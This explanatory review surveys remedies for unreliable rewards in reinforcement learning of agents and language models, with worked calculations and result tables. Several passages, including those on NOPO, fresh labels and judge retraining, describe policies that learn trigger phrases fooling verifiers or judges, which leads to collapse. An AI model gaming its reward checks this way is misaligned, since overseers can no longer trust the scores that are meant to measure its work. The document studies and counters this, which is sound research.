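Most of the improvement came simply from training on the judge's verdicts. Sumyk and Kosovan write that raw rewards slightly harmed performance on OSWorld, but in their own figures it rose by at least 10 points.

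Correcting the rewards added 5.1 points on average when each system had its own agent and 1.6 when a single agent trained on all three. One would expect the opposite, because with a single agent the correction can balance the systems' different error rates. When an agent trains on only one system, the correction shifts and scales the rewards for every task by the same amounts. PPO's value function learns to absorb the shift, so the correction should mostly act like a larger learning rate. A run with raw rewards and a larger learning rate would show how much of the 5.1 points comes from this effect.

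Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens. They suggest estimating separate rates for each type of task or application.

### Cleaner labels or more trials

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for accurate rewards on a few attempts or rough rewards on many. Timor and colleagues analyse this choice for REINFORCE when the errors average zero. Let c be the cost of labelling one attempt and σ²(c) the error variance at that price. A budget B buys B/c attempts, so the extra variance in the gradient is at most proportional to

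$$\frac{\sigma^2(c)}{B/c} = \frac{c\,\sigma^2(c)}{B}$$

The best price is therefore the one with the lowest c σ²(c), which depends on how quickly money buys accuracy:

| How error variance falls with price | Best use of the budget |
|---|---|
| Faster than 1/c, for example 1/c² | The most accurate labels |
| As 1/c | Any price works equally well |
| Slower than 1/c, for example 1/√c | The cheapest labels and more attempts |
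| In a straight line to zero at some top price | Either extreme; half the top price is worst |
| Towards a floor that no price removes | The cheapest labels and more attempts |

Averaging the ratings of three independent annotators cuts the error variance to a third and costs three times as much as using one.

The analysis counts only the cost of labels and the variance from label errors. Suppose a label costs $1 and has an error variance of 4, and the gradient would vary by 1 per attempt even with perfect labels. With $300, using one label per attempt gives a total variance of (1 + 4)/300 = 0.017, which is better than the (1 + 1.33)/100 = 0.023 from averaging three. If each attempt also costs $5 of robot time, averaging three labels is better, with a variance of 2.33/37.5 = 0.06 rather than 5/50 = 0.10. Careful labeling is therefore easier to justify for robots than for chatbots.

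More trials don't reduce systematic errors, so a developer who suspects them should spend the money on removing their cause. If none of the annotators can see the soil in the camera's footage, adding a second camera will help more than collecting another thousand clips.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more trials make up for random verifier errors. It added false positives and false negatives to GSM8K rewards and found that two small Qwen2.5 models stayed less accurate than with clean rewards, even when they generated many more answers per prompt. This result is compatible with the prediction that noisy training eventually catches up. More answers per prompt make each GRPO update more precise, but the average update is still smaller than with clean rewards, so catching up would also take more updates.

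### Recovering correct answers that a verifier rejected

When a verifier rejects correct answers because of their format, a second verifier can recheck the rejections. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. (The figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, which depends on how many it accepts.)

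These errors can stop GRPO from learning from a prompt, because when the checker rejects every correct answer, all the answers get the same reward. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about 50% of prompts, while the language models found none for only 35%.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 159,000 examples, half of them correct. It runs only on answers the checker has rejected, so it adds just 6% overhead to training. Xu, Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 questions chosen because they had produced false negatives. They also built HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check.

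| Model | Rewards from | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Checker | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Checker and TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checker | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checker and TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math. Without it, the average gain is only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. TinyV would probably help less on ordinary training sets, which contain fewer false negatives than these 5,000 questions.

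TinyV can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the only errors it can add are false positives. Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported. That rate matters most for answers unlike those TinyV was trained on, since a policy may learn to write wrong answers that TinyV accepts.

### Filtering unreliable human approval

People who train an agent by approving or disapproving of its actions also make mistakes. CANDERE-COACH, a method by Li, Das and Taylor (2024), filters this feedback during training, before it reaches the policy. According to Sumyk and Kosovan, the method remained robust under substantial noise. A reward correction keeps every label and adjusts its value, while a filter has to separate reliable labels from unreliable ones. This is hardest for unfamiliar behaviour, where disapproval that the filter did not predict may be a mistake or the first sign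 of a real problem.

### Learning only from rejections

Some checks, such as running a program on a few tests, can prove an answer wrong but not right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that about 20% to 67% of the programs that passed such tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

Their method, NOPO, never reinforces an accepted answer. It only makes rejected answers less likely, with a push of

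$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{1+\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi\right)^{\kappa}}$$

Here c is the number of the group's G answers that passed, π is the rejected answer's current probability, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and κ sets how quickly the push against the rejected answer fades as π falls. If 4 of 16 answers pass and κ is 1, the push starts at 0.25 and drops to 0.045 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. If no answer passes, the push is zero, because the rejections give no information about which answers should replace the rejected ones.

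With 16 tries per problem, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems across five benchmarks after NOPO, 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. NOPO also generalized better to unfamiliar problems. The model solved 23.7% of problems from three sets of programming problems before training. After training on a different set, it solved 29.5% of them with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO.

The gain largely disappears when the model has only one try. On the programming problems it had trained for, it solved 26.9% after training with NOPO and 37.2% after training with GRPO, compared with 25.0% before training. NOPO therefore suits tasks where the model can make many attempts and something else can pick out a good one. It also needs a verifier that catches many mistakes. On olympiad mathematics, where the model checked its own answers and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, NOPO did worse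 than GRPO for the larger of the two models tested.

NOPO doesn't eliminate exploitable false positives. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 5% are wrong but contain a trigger that always passes the verifier, and the verifier rejects the other 75%. If training removed all the rejected answers and kept the rest in the same proportions, the share of answers containing the trigger would rise from 5% to 20%.

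### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

A KL penalty can prevent extreme collapse, but it also lowers final accuracy when the reward errors are random. Rad and colleagues therefore recommend it for stability but not as a substitute for a good verifier.

The penalty limits good and bad new behaviour alike. In the office with the slate lobby, a penalty of strength 0.1 limited pouring there to 6% and kept the true reward at 0.66, when an unpenalised robot would have earned 0. If the lobby floor were living moss and pouring there really earned 0.90, the same penalty would still limit it to 6%, and the robot would earn 0.71 instead of 0.90. The penalty raises the true reward by 0.66 if the high score is false and lowers it by 0.19 if the score is true, so it is worth having if the chance of a false score is above about 22%.

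An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward only where reward models disagree. The developer trains several models and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from their average score. Suppose five models score pouring in the lobby at 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. The average is 0.80, above the 0.72 for the ferns. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to 0.62. The score for the ferns, on which the models nearly agree, drops only to 0.70, so the robot goes back to them.

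This penalty on disagreement between the reward models is more selective than a KL penalty because it doesn't penalise new behaviour that the models agree on. But the five models could give moss the same scores as slate, and the robot would then avoid moss too. The penalty also doesn't help if every model has learned the same wrong rule.

In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering experiment, averaging provided most of the benefit, while extra caution also reduced watering of familiar plants. Averaging alone, which also worked for McKinney and colleagues, may therefore be a better first step than a strong penalty.

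### Fresh labels on what the agent does now

Penalties keep the agent away from states where the reward may be wrong. New labels can correct the reward in those states, as they did in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments and in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reward repair.

How often a model needs correct rewards depends on the error. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay in learning. Preventing a collapse took every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger. This is probably because correct rewards can't help much once correct answers have almost disappeared. If only 0.6% of answers are correct, just 2.4% of groups of four contain one, and GRPO learns nothing from the other groups.

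Which problems are labeled can matter as much as how many. In a study that used the model's most common answer to each problem as the answer key, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

A developer can also retrain the judge on outputs that fooled it, as Gupta and Joshi describe for the judge in *AdvJudge-Zero*. Retraining cut the average number of false positives during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the earlier collapses. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so retraining may have to continue as the policy changes.

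*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) generates such failures without relying on a policy to find them. A language model trained to give good answers proposes likely next words, and the method picks those that lower the reward model's score. This should produce a good answer with a falsely low score. A second language model is trained to give bad answers, and the method picks from its likely words those that raise the score, which should produce a bad answer with a falsely high score. The method then retrains the reward model with these answers added in pairs, labeling the better answer in each pair as preferred.

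Reward models trained this way were more robust on average to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelt harmful words, and they stayed about as accurate on ordinary answers. But the method had a clear advantage over simpler searches only in finding good answers with low scores. The simpler searches were about as good at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the ones a policy exploits. The method also assumes that each generated answer is as good or bad as intended, so Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding human labels.

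### Wider training environments

Training in more varied environments makes fewer states unfamiliar. It can teach the agent the right goal, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels, but only if the reward is correct in the new environments. For the robot among the bark-covered pots, the reward model had to be trained on more varied data first.

Removing every task with unreliable rewards from training may leave an agent unprepared for such tasks. In experiments by Xu, Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on questions with simple answers and 58.6% after training on harder-to-check questions, even though the checker rejected many of its correct answers to the harder-to-check questions. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

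Adding variety to training helps only if it matches how later states will differ. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to training, which helped their agent in one other environment but not in another. The reward model in *Divergent Paths* benefited from extra agents but not from extra benchmarks.

| Remedy | Errors it addresses | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rewards | Random errors | Error rates that hold for current behaviour | 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models and Dr. GRPO (*Noise-corrected GRPO*); 1.6 or 5.1 points for computer use (Sumyk and Kosovan) |
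| More trials | Random errors with an average of zero | Cheap attempts | Proof for REINFORCE (Timor and colleagues); larger groups did not close the gap in GRPO with a noisy verifier |
| Second verifier for rejected answers | False negatives | Examples of wrongly rejected answers; few false positives of its own | 2.6 and 2.8 points, mostly on hard-to-check answers (Xu, Li and colleagues) |
| Filtered feedback | Mistaken human approval | A way to recognise mistakes | Robust under substantial noise, according to Sumyk and Kosovan |
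| Learning only from rejections | False positives | Reliable rejections that catch many mistakes | 3.9 points above GRPO with 16 tries, but well below it with one try on programming problems (Xu, He and colleagues) |
| KL penalty | False high scores far from the starting policy | A good reference model | Limits collapse but lowers final accuracy (Rad and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty penalty | False high scores in states unfamiliar to the reward model | Reward models that disagree there | Less watering of an untested plant, and slightly less of familiar ones (Mohammedalamen and Bowling) |
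| Fresh labels | False positives the agent learns to trigger | Reliable labels on current behaviour | Correct rewards on every second step to prevent collapse (Gupta and Joshi) |
| Retraining on generated failures | Wrong scores for altered answers | Generated answers of known quality | More robust on average to four kinds of change (Pathmanathan and Huang) |
| Wider training environments | Wrong goals and wrong reward rules | Correct rewards in the new environments | Helps for some new tasks and not others (Liu and colleagues; *Divergent Paths*) |
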